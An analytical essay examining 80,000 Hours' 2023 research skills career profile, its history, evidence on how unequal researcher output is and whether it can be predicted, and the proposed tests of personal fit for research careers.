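# 80,000 Hours' research skills profile and its use in AI safety, governance and strategy research

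## What the profile is and where it came from, 2021 to 2024

*Research skills* is a free online guide for people wondering whether to become researchers. Benjamin Hilton wrote it in 2023 for 80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. He makes a case for research as a career, explains how to judge whether you would be good at it and how to begin, and offers advice on choosing a field and a question. The guide is one of a series of eight that 80,000 Hours calls skill profiles.

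### The organisation and its terms

William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in October 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours a person works in a lifetime. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. 80,000 Hours (2026) still counts itself part of that movement but aims at a much wider audience of English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45. It runs a website, a podcast, a video programme, one-to-one advising, a headhunting service and a job board.

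Since April 2025, staff at 80,000 Hours have put their new effort into AI. They announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that they would concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and would keep their existing pages online. The profile is one of those pages. Hilton wrote it before the shift, for readers with a wider range of interests, and it covers pandemics and economics at length as well as AI.

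By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million from donors (80,000 Hours, *Our donors*). More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Two terms run through all of the advice. Personal fit, roughly speaking, is your chance of excelling in a particular job. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* has a stricter definition in a footnote: the ratio between how productive you would be in a job over the long term and the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone who would do exactly as well as those others has a fit of 1, and someone who would do twice as well has a fit of 2. The ratio then works as a multiplier:

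total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

Suppose the top 30% of people in a career produce twice as much as the average. A career where you expect to be in the top 30% is then a better choice than one where you expect to be average, unless the second career does more than twice as much good on average.

The second term is career capital, which 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* uses for the skills, connections, qualifications and savings that put you in a position to do more good later. Fit multiplies career capital as well as the value of the work itself, because people who do well in a job also gain reputation, contacts and money faster.

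### From career paths to skills

80,000 Hours used to organise much of its advice around career paths, meaning particular roles on particular problems. In June 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy and was then leading it, published an alternative. He suggested that people think first about aptitudes, which are skill sets that a person can build in many jobs and apply to many problems. He listed nine, including running organisations, working inside political institutions, communicating ideas, software engineering, and research on the big questions that matter most for the long-run future.

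Karnofsky's main reason for focusing on aptitudes was that they are easier to test than career paths. Whether a job comes up on a given path depends a good deal on luck, so a person who aims at one path may wait a long time and learn little about how well they would have done. But someone who wants to know whether they can do research on large open questions can pick one, write up a view and see what informed readers think of it, all without an employer. Karnofsky also guessed that the differences between people within one aptitude are mostly much larger than the differences between aptitudes, which would make finding out what you are good at more urgent than ranking the options.

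He made exceptions for academia and information security, where he saw little difference between an aptitude and a path. Academics, for example, climb a fixed ladder from doctorate to tenure. He also thought independent research on large questions was one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at, even though it is easy to test, because it demands so much self-direction.

80,000 Hours launched its own series in February 2024. The eight skill sets were policy and politics, organisation-building, research, communicating ideas, software and technology, experience with an emerging power such as China, engineering, and expertise in a pressing problem. In *Our new series on building skills*, the staff wrote that Karnofsky's post and discussions with him had partly inspired the focus on skills, and that they broadly agreed with him. Like the layout, Hilton's exercises for people teaching themselves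 research and his milestones for judging their progress follow Karnofsky's closely, sometimes word for word.

However, the staff put a different reason first. They thought many readers were giving up too much career capital by choosing jobs for immediate impact. Their rule of thumb for correcting this was to build useful skills. They applied it even to urgent problems, writing that whether to take a PhD in machine learning does not depend much on how soon you expect advanced AI.

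### Versions of the page

80,000 Hours first published the profile on 18 September 2023, before the series launch, and updated it on 14 December 2023, according to the listing for the audio version of Hilton (2023), *Research skills*. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists the same two months and shows that the pages on policy, software and specialist knowledge also first appeared in September. Hilton is a former civil servant with master's degrees in economics and theoretical physics.

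The text has barely changed since, and its argument, figures and examples are still those of 2023. The headings in the audio listing from December 2023 match those on the page in July 2026, including the grammatical error in "Find jobs that use a research skills". Compared with the copy stored in October 2025, the July 2026 copy of 80,000 Hours' *Research skills* replaces "Open Philanthropy" with "Coefficient Giving" in three places, renames several links to career reviews, and adds one more career review and a podcast episode. As a result, one researcher now appears to have joined Coefficient Giving in 2016, nine years before the name existed.

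Some of the linked material is out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Research into global priorities*, which reviews a path Hilton recommends, now carries a warning that it is out of date and that some of the organisations it highlighted have closed.

### The case for research

Hilton begins with Norman Borlaug, an agricultural scientist who bred high-yielding, disease-resistant wheat. Between 1965 and 1970, wheat production in India and Pakistan almost doubled, and Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. Hilton repeats the claim that these developments saved up to a billion people from famine. In the sentence he quotes in support, the credit goes to "Green Revolution technology" as a whole, which includes the work of many people. Some estimates of the number saved by Borlaug's wheat are in the tens of millions.

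The other hero is Alan Turing, who proposed the modern computer in a 1936 paper and broke German naval codes in the Second World War. Hilton reasons that the codebreaking let the Allies land in Normandy about a year earlier, that the war killed 10 million people a year, and that Turing may therefore have saved about 10 million lives. The historians behind the claim about Normandy spoke of Turing "and his group", and of a delay of "perhaps" a year or longer. The historian Jack Copeland, whose argument Effective Altruism Concepts' *research careers* summarises, arrived at 14 to 21 million lives by supposing that the war would have lasted another two to three years, which works out at 7 million deaths a year. The two estimates differ on both the length of the delay and the number of deaths per year, so neither is accurate to better than an order of magnitude. They make it plausible that a few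 researchers have had enormous effects, but they give little idea of what an ordinary research career achieves, because the profile includes both men for having succeeded.

Hilton himself concedes that research today probably does less good per person than it once did, since there are nearly 25 times as many researchers as in 1930 and new ideas take more and more effort to find. He cites 2017 work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He replies that researchers are still few, since academics make up only about 0.1% of the population and research and development takes about 2.5% of GDP. If so few people account for a large share of progress, he argues, their average contribution must be significant. But a newcomer's impact depends on the return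 from adding one more researcher, which by his own account has been falling.

So his argument depends more on his theoretical reasons. Nobody pays researchers in proportion to the good they do. The benefits often arrive decades later, and patents usually cannot protect them; Turing made no money from the computer. A person who cares more about social value than profit can therefore find valuable work that companies have left undone. Ideas also spread very easily once someone has had them, and they build on each other, so even an idea that later goes out of date may have sped up the one that replaced it. These are good reasons to expect markets to supply too little of the most useful research. Governments and universities fill more of this gap in some fields than in others, which is why the advice depends so much on the choice of field and question.

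Hilton then says that expert researchers seem to be a key bottleneck for the problems on 80,000 Hours' own list. Preventing engineered pandemics takes people who can identify the worst risks and develop vaccines. Making AI safe takes technical work on the design of machine learning systems and policy work on how governments should respond. He and his colleagues are unsure why so many of the promising approaches involve research, but he suggests it is partly because they prefer neglected problems, and in small, undeveloped areas nobody yet knows what the best solutions are. If so, the bottleneck partly results from how 80,000 Hours picks its problems, and readers who would rather work on a problem with well-tested solutions have less reason to become researchers.

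Researchers' output appears to vary widely, so someone with unusually good fit can expect to achieve far more than the average researcher. Research training also leaves other careers open, though how many depends on the subject. Quantitative researchers can move into data science, finance or government, while academic historians have far fewer options.

### Three forms of research

By research skills Hilton means, broadly, the ability to make progress on difficult intellectual problems. He divides them into three forms.

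Academic research answers fairly fundamental questions that a discipline considers valuable. Academics have a clear path to follow. They choose a field, earn a PhD, publish a lot under good mentors in temporary posts, secure tenure, and then turn to whatever seems most valuable to society. They gain credibility and unusual freedom over their time. They also face strong incentives to stay in academia, and Hilton thinks many stay longer than they should. His example of an academic researcher is Turing, which is a little odd, since wartime codebreaking was government work on an immediate practical problem.

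Hilton uses the term "practical but big picture research" for work that starts with an important question and then looks for a method. Universities reward work on questions that a field's tools can settle decisively, and Hilton thinks the most important questions are rarely of that kind. Examples include how hard it will be to make advanced AI do what people intend, and how likely a pandemic worse than COVID-19 is in the next ten years. Researchers can at best weigh many weak pieces of evidence and reach a reasonable judgement. They do this work at nonprofit institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI or Our World in Data, or on their own. It doesn't require a PhD and has no established career path. Hilton suggests investigative journalism, some kinds of consulting, investment research and forecasting as training, since all of them involve messy judgement calls.

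His leading example here is Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy on a framework for estimating when AI might transform the world. A footnote discloses that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and the profile also points independent researchers there for grants. A good part of the framework, the leading example and the money all come from one organisation.

Applied research aims at a more immediate practical result, such as a vaccine, a new type of solar cell or a meat substitute. Companies and think tanks do much of it, and it overlaps with engineering. Hilton counts policy research as applied, along with the work of Neel, a mathematics graduate who disliked writing papers and went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he studies the inner workings of AI models.

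People often move between the forms, most commonly from academic to applied work. But Hilton warns that someone who excels at academic research may be poorly suited to the other two.

### Choosing a field and a question

Hilton gives three factors for choosing a field: personal fit, the likely impact of research in that field on pressing problems, and the back-up options it leaves. He favours machine learning and computer science, the parts of biology relevant to pandemics, economics, engineering, and international relations and political science. He suggests mathematics for the undecided, because it is fairly easy to move from a mathematics PhD into most of the others. Philosophy and history contain important topics, but they are unusually hard to advance in.

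Hilton is less clear about how to combine the factors. In one place he suggests making a shortlist based on relevance and back-up options, then choosing from it by fit. In another he wants the choice to rest heavily on fit, with relevance to pressing problems serving "at least as a tie-breaker". A gifted historian would rule out history under the first procedure but might well stay in it under the second. The multiplier from *Personal fit* works better here than either procedure, because a large enough advantage in fit can make up for a less relevant field. Hilton seems to accept this when he adds that he would be excited to see some readers go into history, psychology or neuroscience.

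Once researchers have a field, a craft and some freedom, they must choose what to work on. The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask scientists what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they were not working on them. (*The Hamming Question*, a forum post, links the anecdote to his 1986 talk "You and your research".) Hilton does not insist that everyone work on the single most important question, but he thinks researchers often drift into narrow specialities and lose track of the questions that matter. He grants that following curiosity has some merit because discovery is hard to predict. Darwin's records of birds on a few islands, for example, became evidence for the theory of evolution. Still, he thinks researchers can improve their odds by looking for questions that are important to a pressing problem, neglected by other researchers, and tractable, meaning they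 can see a way to make progress. A good question does at least moderately well on all three. Nobody should work on a perpetual motion machine, for example, because it would solve the world's energy problems but cannot be built.

Much of this advice comes from 80,000 Hours' *How to do important research* (2012), including the perpetual motion machine, an earlier form of the three-part test and most of the signs of neglect. The signs are reasons why capable people might pass over a question that deserves their attention. Answering it may earn little money because the people who would benefit are poor or not yet born. Governments may lack a motive for similar reasons, or because those affected live abroad or do not organise. People may also neglect a question irrationally, because they find it hard to care in proportion to the size of a problem or to reason about small probabilities. Within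 universities, useful work may have lower status than mathematical and theoretical work. Researchers also tend to stay in the field where they started, so new fields and questions that fall between two disciplines get less attention. Even a familiar question may offer opportunities to someone who brings methods from another field, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman did in economics.

Any of these signs can also appear in a question that others avoid for a good reason, usually because nobody knows how to answer it. Hilton's check is to ask how we would know if there were progress, which also dates from 2012.

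He acknowledges a larger difficulty, which is that often only someone who is already an expert in the field can identify a particularly promising question, because competent researchers will have taken the obvious opportunities. (The 2012 version said "the most promising opportunities", which implied that even an expert would find little.) This is manageable for academics, because doctoral students work for years on questions that a supervisor has helped to choose, and need independent judgement only later. It is much more serious for independent big-picture researchers, who have no supervisor and have to choose a question at the start.

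## How unequal research output is, and whether it can be predicted, 1957 to 2025

80,000 Hours advises readers to give personal fit more weight in research than in most other work. The advice is sound only if researchers differ enormously in how much they produce and people can tell early on, at least roughly, where they will fall in that range. If the differences were as unpredictable as lottery winnings, people would have no way to judge their fit in advance.

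Hilton blurs the two at one point. He accepts in 80,000 Hours' profile that nobody can fully predict at the start of a career who will do well, but reasons that the spread is so large that some reliable prediction is probably still possible. A large spread makes a good prediction more valuable, but it doesn't make one any easier to get. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), are more careful. They distinguish "ex-post" performance, which anyone can measure once the work is done, from "ex-ante" performance, which is what the best available methods would have predicted. (Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and Hilton appears to be summarising this review when he writes that "we" found output more predictable in research than elsewhere.)

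### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small share of people or papers accounts for a large share of the total. The most common kind in studies of researchers is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together, much as an ordinary bell curve arises when they add up.

Mathematicians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls away more slowly than an exponential curve. Every log-normal distribution passes that test, including some in which people barely differ. What matters is σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms. The share of the total that comes from the top 1% is

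share = Φ(σ − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below x. With σ at 0.1, the top 1% produce 1.3% of the total. With σ at 0.5 they produce 3.4%, at 1 they produce 9%, and at 2 they produce 37%. So it isn't enough to show that output is log-normal, or that it depends on several things multiplied together. If output were simply the product of two independent traits that each vary as much as IQ scores do, the top 1% would produce only about 1.6% of it. Daniel and Todd likewise advise people to ask how heavy a tail is and not merely whether it is heavy.

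### Shockley's laboratories

William Shockley, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor, became curious about differences in productivity while managing a research group at Bell Laboratories. *Productivity of a Scientist*, the first chapter of *The Science of Science*, describes how he collected the publication records of staff at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. In a 1957 paper, he reported that the number of papers per person followed a log-normal distribution, with most people publishing very little and a few publishing many times the average.

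Shockley's explanation was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish anything. They must find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make use of criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and make the changes that referees ask for. If the odds of clearing each hurdle are p₁ to p₈, the rate of publication is proportional to

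p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at three of these steps and equal at the rest will publish eight times as much.

Hilton gives the example of a person who is 50% above average on all eight factors, and correctly calculates that 1.5 to the eighth power is about 26. But he doesn't mention how rare such a person would be. If, for illustration, the factors are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about one person in 44 is at least 50% above average on any given factor. The chance of being that far above average on all eight is about 7 in 100 trillion, so it is very unlikely that anyone like this has ever lived. In this model, the top 1% of researchers produce at least about five times as much as the median researcher.

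The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all eight were perfectly correlated, one person in 44 would be 50% above average on all of them, and the top 1% would start at nearly 40 times the median. Real abilities presumably fall between independence and perfect correlation. Hilton's version also leaves out an upper limit. Shockley's factors are probabilities of success, which cannot exceed 1, so nobody can be 50% better than average at a step that the average researcher completes more than two-thirds of the time.

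Like Shockley's data, later and much larger datasets show that paper counts are very uneven. *Productivity of a Scientist* shows a log-normal curve fitted to more than 3 million authors who published between 1969 and 2004. It also describes a study of more than 15 million scientists active from 1996 to 2011, in which fewer than 1% published at least one paper every year. They published 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

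Paper counts are a poor guide to achievement, though. Technicians in some fields have their names on hundreds of papers, and some researchers split one result into as many publications as they can. The chapter calls productivity the least predictive of the many measures of scientific excellence, because most prolific scientists make no lasting contribution, even though great scientists tend to publish a lot. Hilton argues that the best academics are underpaid because they may produce ten times as much as others on similar salaries, but this is only true if the extra output is worth as much as the rest.

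His other evidence that good researchers are rare is what he calls a survey of biomedical researchers, which consists of interviews with three people, whose answers he prints in a footnote. John Todd, a professor of medical genetics at Cambridge, would choose a good researcher over £500,000 a year but not over £5 million, and thought one good person could do the work of five. Andrew McMichael, who works on HIV vaccines, would choose the person over an extra grant but found £500,000 hard to turn down. The immunologist Katie Ewer said that her field would move faster with as much funding as HIV research, and that anyone not uniquely gifted would probably do better to earn money elsewhere and give it to science. All three value good people, but they don't agree that people are scarcer than money, and only John Todd estimates how much researchers differ.

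### Citations

Hilton also reports that about 47% of papers in science journals had never been cited, more than 80% had ten citations or fewer, and the top 0.1% had more than 1,000. The first two figures match those in Redner's *How Popular is Your Paper?* (1998), which counted citations up to June 1997 for 783,339 papers published in 1981. Redner found that 368,110 of them had no citations and 633,391 had ten or fewer.

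The profile's third figure makes papers with 1,000 citations seem about ten times as common as they were. Only 64 of the papers, or roughly 0.01%, had more than 1,000 citations. The top 0.1% would be about 783 papers. Since 282 papers had more than 500 citations and 2,103 had more than 200, the cutoff for that group must be between 200 and 500 citations. The distribution is still very unequal, given that the average was fewer than nine citations per paper.

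Researchers have also disagreed about the shape of the far tail. Redner thought it followed a power law, in which the number of papers with x citations falls in proportion to 1/x³. *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007) reports that a later analysis of 110 years of the *Physical Review* journals found that a log-normal fitted better. A power law would eventually put far more weight on the most extreme papers, but Daniel and Todd point out that the two are hard to tell apart from data. These curves therefore don't support confident extrapolation to the one-in-a-million researcher.

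A larger problem is that evidence about papers may not apply to the people who write them. Hilton says that a similar pattern seems to hold across individual researchers, but Redner deliberately studied papers and not authors. If all researchers had the same ability and each paper's success were a matter of luck, a few papers would still collect most of the citations, and much of the difference between researchers would average out over a long career. Success can also lead to more success. Redner suggested that a paper becoming known attracts citations faster because it already has some, and *How a "Hit" is Born* describes how famous scientists tend to receive more credit than they are due. Hilton himself warns about such effects and says readers shouldn't take the citation figures at face value.

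### Research compared with other jobs

Daniel and Todd compared output across many kinds of work. For scientists they relied mainly on a 2016 paper in *Science* by Sinatra and colleagues, who analysed more than 450,000 publications in the *Physical Review* journals. For ordinary jobs they used a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter and colleagues.

| Measure of output | Share of the total from the top 1% | Where the top 1% starts, as a multiple of the median |
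|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, split between co-authors | 26% | 16 |
| Career citations, physicists with long careers | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Career papers, the same physicists | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Work of medium complexity, such as cooking | 1.8% (3.7% in the review) | 1.7 |
| Work of low complexity, such as delivering mail | 1.5% (3.0% in the review) | 1.4 |

The shares in the last two rows differ from those in the review, which seem to be twice as high as they should be. Daniel and Todd give the standard deviation of output in medium-complexity jobs as 0.318 of the mean. In a bell curve with that spread, the top 1% produce about 1.8% of the total. The review's figure of 3.7% would be impossible, because the top 1% start at only 1.7 times the median. The same correction lowers the figure for low-complexity jobs from 3.0% to 1.5%. Daniel and Todd use the 3.7% to argue that scientists'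 paper counts are hardly more concentrated than the output of cooks, but with the corrected figure they are about twice as concentrated. On this point, the evidence supports the profile more than Daniel and Todd suggest.

The table also shows how much the results depend on whom each study counts. The *Nature* row covers only scientists with roughly above-average citations in that journal, and the physicists all kept publishing for at least 20 years. Neither group includes the many people who leave research after a doctorate. Output would probably be more unequal among everyone who starts a PhD than among those who stay in research, and part of a student's uncertainty about fit is whether they will stay.

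Even so, the physicists' figures are much lower than Hilton's 26. The top 1% receive about 7% of the citations, and the top fifth receive half. Hilton concludes that people should judge a research career mainly by their chances of a really big success. That makes more sense for start-ups, where a tiny group produces nearly all the value, than for a field where 93% of the citations go to the other 99% of researchers. Daniel and Todd found that the top 1% of companies funded by Y Combinator accounted for more than 80% of the group's total market value. The social value of research may well be more concentrated than its citations, but citation data cannot show that.

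### Predicting success from early papers

Sinatra and colleagues also tried to separate skill from luck. As Daniel and Todd describe the model, the number of citations a paper receives within ten years is

citations = Q × p

where Q belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, while p is luck, which varies afresh with each paper and has the same distribution for everyone. The researchers estimated the model on 2,887 physicists with long careers, and found that a version with no differences in Q did not fit the data. So some scientists do reliably write papers that attract more citations than other people's. For any single paper, luck matters more than Q. Over a whole career the luck mostly averages out.

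Q varies much less than career citations. The top 1% of scientists by Q start at 2.9 times the median. The equivalent figure is 7.5 times for career citations and 9.4 times for the luck of a single paper. By Daniel and Todd's own preferred measure, Q is slightly less concentrated than the upper half of a bell curve, although they describe it as heavy-tailed. Q would also capture anything besides ability that stays fairly constant over a career, such as a fashionable speciality or a famous laboratory, even though they call it an ability factor.

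A scientist's most-cited paper was as likely to be an early one as a late one. In 2018, Liu and colleagues found that successes cluster in "hot streaks", which also begin at random points in a career. A lack of early hits is therefore weak evidence that a researcher who keeps publishing will never have one.

Estimates of Q from the first 6, 10 or 15 years of publications identified future Nobel laureates better than other measures did, while the number of papers was barely better than chance. The estimates depend on citations ten years after publication, so one based on a scientist's first six years of papers isn't available until year 16. Sinatra and colleagues also used scientists' first 20 papers to predict their h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. But for about 40% of those who went on to write more than 70 papers, their actual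 h-index was more than two standard deviations from the prediction.

This is good evidence that past citations predict future ones, and is Daniel and Todd's main reason for thinking that predicted performance in science is heavy-tailed. It doesn't help someone deciding whether to start a PhD, because they have no citations yet.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

For evidence available before a research career begins, Hilton relies on a study of the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for secondary-school students. He writes that two economists at the International Monetary Fund looked at maths professors' Olympiad scores and found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations.

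The study is Agarwal and Gaule (2020), *Invisible Geniuses*. Only Agarwal was at the IMF. Gaule was at the University of Bath, both then and when the two circulated a draft, Agarwal and Gaulé (2019), *Invisible Geniuses*. They followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, not maths professors, and only about 22% of those competitors went on to earn a PhD in mathematics. This makes the study more useful for Hilton's purpose, because a sample of professors would have left out talented people who achieved nothing in mathematics. The accepted version gives 4.3% more citations per point, while Daniel and Todd quote the 4.5% from a 2018 version.

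Scores run from 0 to 42, and ten more points go with about 54% more citations on average. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. Daniel and Todd note that the link with citations was almost as strong among contestants who completed a PhD, so who stayed in mathematics doesn't fully explain it. The prestige of a medal doesn't seem to explain it either. Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020) compares contestants who just reached the score for a medal, or for a better one, with those who just missed it, and finds no clear difference in their later careers, although the estimates are imprecise.

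However, individuals fall far from the average that the slope describes. The score, country and year of competition together account for about 14% of the variation in the logarithm of publications, 15% for citations, and 0.1% for winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the score alone accounts for only a few percent of the variation in publications or citations. Part of the reason is that everyone in the sample was already exceptional. A test of mathematical ability would probably separate people better across the whole population, but most people choosing between research careers are also a selected group.

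Opportunity matters as well as talent. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. (They report these gaps as 34% and 56%, which are differences in logarithms.) They could not tell how much of this was due to worse universities, lack of money or different ambitions. But if people with equal scores differ this much in output, some of the spread in researchers' output must reflect their circumstances, and a forecast of someone's output has to consider where they will be able to work.

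A follow-up study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), matched 37,244 participants in five science Olympiads, which people enter as teenagers, with the winners of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 gold medallists from the Mathematical Olympiad had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful of the universities examined. About 95% of the prizewinners had never taken part in any of the five Olympiads, though some were at school before the competitions had spread widely. The link between competing and winning a prize was much weaker outside mathematics. Only one prizewinner had competed in the chemistry Olympiad and none had competed in the biology Olympiad, which is a serious gap for a guide that recommends biology to people worried about pandemics.

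### How much a prediction is worth

How much people can gain by following their fit depends on how unequal output is and how accurately it can be predicted. Suppose that career output is log-normal and as unequal as the physicists' citations, and that an early test explains 15% of the variation in log output, about as much as the whole Olympiad regression does. A researcher who finishes at the 99th percentile of output would produce about five times the average. But someone who scores at the 99th percentile on the test could expect to produce only about twice the average, because most of what separates researchers is still unknown when they take it. That is a personal fit of about 2 in the multiplier that 80,000 Hours uses. If the test explained half of the variation, the same score would imply a fit of about 3.4.

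Daniel and Todd were similarly cautious after their review. They still thought that large, partly predictable differences were common in complex work, and that it was often reasonable to act on that assumption. But they called this a best guess, "debatable rather than conclusively established", and wrote that the investigation had probably made them a little less confident that highly heavy-tailed predicted performance is widespread. Hilton's profile, written two years later, does not mention these reservations.

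## The signs of fit and the cheap tests proposed in 2023

In 80,000 Hours' profile, Hilton encourages people to try research and see how it goes, because success is hard to predict. He also lists some signs of fit to look for beforehand, but a beginner can check only a few of them.

### The signs

Grades are the easiest sign to check. Hilton asks whether you got a first in Britain, or a grade point average above 3.5 in the United States. Graduate students can look at their class rank, if they can find it. Doctoral students can ask whether they have published in a top journal, which is easier in some disciplines than in others. Hilton thinks such success can suggest a good fit but is "nowhere near sufficient".

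Exams test perhaps two of the eight hurdles that Shockley thought a researcher must clear to publish: making progress on a problem that someone else has chosen, and writing adequately. A student can get a first without ever having found a good problem, recognised a worthwhile result or revised a paper for unfriendly referees. A thesis tests more of these. Effective Thesis, which coaches students who are considering research, therefore advises them in *Testing your fit for a research career* to ask their supervisor about their strengths and weaknesses, send the thesis to other academics, and enter it for awards or try to publish it. It also advises them to look at how fast they improved.

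Hilton's other signs are traits: intelligence, the potential to become obsessed with a topic, grit and self-motivation, openness to new ideas, curiosity, and research taste, which is the ability to notice which questions matter and are worth pursuing. Grades are some evidence of intelligence, and most people know whether they have ever spent months studying a subject by choice. Self-motivation is harder to judge from a degree, because the university sets the questions and the deadlines. Few people would call themselves incurious, so asking yourself whether you're curious doesn't help much. Research taste probably shows last, and because it often takes an expert to spot a promising question, a beginner who can't do it has learned very little about their fit.

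He thinks you learn far less about your fit from your academic record than from trying research. He cites no evidence for this, but some people's experience supports him. In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021), an economist describes starting a PhD partly to find out whether academic research suited them. They hadn't minded taking classes or working as a research assistant, but leading their own speculative, open-ended projects made them miserable.

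Ngo had a similar surprise with a different kind of research. He had enjoyed studying computer science and machine learning, but in his two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team he mostly implemented algorithms, debugged code and scaled up experiments, which he didn't find very exciting. He was much more productive at philosophical work on AI safety, even while DeepMind was paying him to do engineering, and he left to do a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning. Someone who does badly at one kind of research may still be very good at another.

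### The cheap tests

Hilton's first suggestion for students is a summer research project. It shows whether you like the daily work, and it gives you a supervisor who has probably seen other students do something similar. But the supervisor will usually have chosen the question, so the project mostly tests the kind of work the economist didn't mind rather than the kind they hated.

Most of Hilton's other tests involve writing, and you can do them without anyone's permission. You can review an argument closely and explain where you disagree, write up your view on a question, or read the academic literature on a topic and try to reach a conclusion. He tells beginners not to worry about being original, because they can learn a lot by writing down what they currently understand.

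He links to Karnofsky's essay *Learning By Writing* for a method. Karnofsky reads one to three of the most prominent pieces on each side of a question, then writes down and defends a hypothesis long before he is qualified to have one. He lists the weaknesses in his case, reads whatever seems most likely to change his mind, revises the claim or switches sides, and repeats the process many times. He talks to people along the way, but asks for comments on a draft only when he can no longer easily find flaws in it himself. When he investigated whether life has steadily improved throughout history, he first argued that it had, then that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right that modern societies still haven't matched. He now thinks both views are wrong.

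This is a good test of whether you can find holes in your own argument and keep going when nobody is waiting for the result, but not of whether research suits your temperament. Karnofsky has built much of his career on such investigations, yet he still finds them far less pleasant than reading, can't predict when one will end, and calls the process "a bit of a mental health gauntlet". A beginner who hates it may therefore still be suited to research. Because feedback comes late, the test is also less useful for people trying to find out whether they can do the work than for people who already know they can.

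Sarah Constantin's *Fact Posts* (2016) describes a narrower exercise, which Hilton recommends as an easier start. You take an empirical question, such as how common hate crimes are, and collect figures from official statistics and reputable journals while ignoring opinion, including expert opinion. When two figures seem inconsistent, you look into how people collected them until you understand why. This tests curiosity and patience with evidence. One of Constantin's readers doubted that facts can be separated from interpretation so easily. He pointed out that someone who downloads a table of fertility rates and starts drawing conclusions will probably miss the complications in how demographers calculate them.

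Another reader spent about ten hours on a complicated question before asking the experts and near-experts they knew, and was surprised by how close their own answers were to the ones they received. Anyone can do the same and test their work by comparing their answer with an expert's. This works only where experts have an answer, which excludes much of what Hilton calls big-picture research.

Hilton also suggests finding out what backgrounds people in a field usually have, and asking successful researchers what they look for in newcomers. Both are quick and can keep you from preparing for a job that requires a degree you don't have. But you learn more from them about how people get hired than about who does well, and successful researchers may know little about people with the same qualities who failed. Effective Thesis suggests asking broader questions, such as how researchers spend their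 days, which methods they are trying to master and what they wish they had known earlier.

### Four milestones and a time guideline

For people who have started, Hilton sets four milestones:

1. You manage to devote time to building your research skills and communicating what you find.
2. You think you have made and explained several points about important topics in your area that are new, valid and not trivial.
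3. Several people whose judgement you respect, and who have thought seriously about the area, agree with you and feel they have learned something.
4. You are getting to know others interested in the area, in ways that seem likely to lead to funding or jobs.

He thinks the first is often the hardest, because research demands much self-direction. His very rough guideline for independent research is that someone who is an excellent fit can often reach all four in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week. Academics can also compare their progress with that of others in their field, and people in industry or policy can look at how fast they are advancing.

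The part-time figure looks odd because two to three years at one day a week is only 0.4 to 0.6 of a working year. Hilton doesn't explain it, but Karnofsky did when he published the original guideline in 2021. He thought that ideas develop in the background while a person does other things, so a part-time year should be worth more than a fifth of a full-time one. His figures imply that it is worth between a third and a half, which would make each part-time day about 1.7 to 2.5 times as productive as a full-time day. That is believable for someone who can think through an argument outside working hours, but not for someone who has to run experiments.

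Hilton kept most of Karnofsky's wording, but some of the changes matter.

| | Karnofsky, 2021 | Hilton, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Research on the questions that matter most for the long-run future | Milestones for researchers in general; time guideline for independent research |
| Status of the time figure | A very rough guess | A very rough guideline |
| What an excellent fit achieves in that time | Should mostly reach the milestones | Can often reach the milestones |
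| When the clock starts | When a person sets time aside and intends to try | Not stated |
| Chance of success | Generally low | Not stated |
| What reviewers should do | Agree | Agree, learn something, and feel free to say that the work is going badly |

A reader of the 2023 version could reasonably start timing the test only once they were working steadily. Karnofsky ruled this out because getting down to work is one of the hardest parts. He also told people to use the test to find out whether the work was enjoyable, interesting or useful, and not to treat it as an attempt to get a job. The 2023 version leaves out that advice and his warning about the success rate, so someone who falls short may think they have failed at something most people manage.

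On the other hand, missing the deadline is weaker evidence of poor fit if excellent people "can often" reach the milestones in time than if they "should". Suppose that one in five people who try are an excellent fit, and that 10% of the rest reach the milestones in time anyway. If 90% of the excellent people reach them in time, someone who misses the deadline has only about a 3% chance of being an excellent fit. If 60% do, the chance is 10%. Missing the deadline should therefore count against you, but neither Karnofsky nor Hilton gives data on how many people of either kind succeed, so nobody can say how much.

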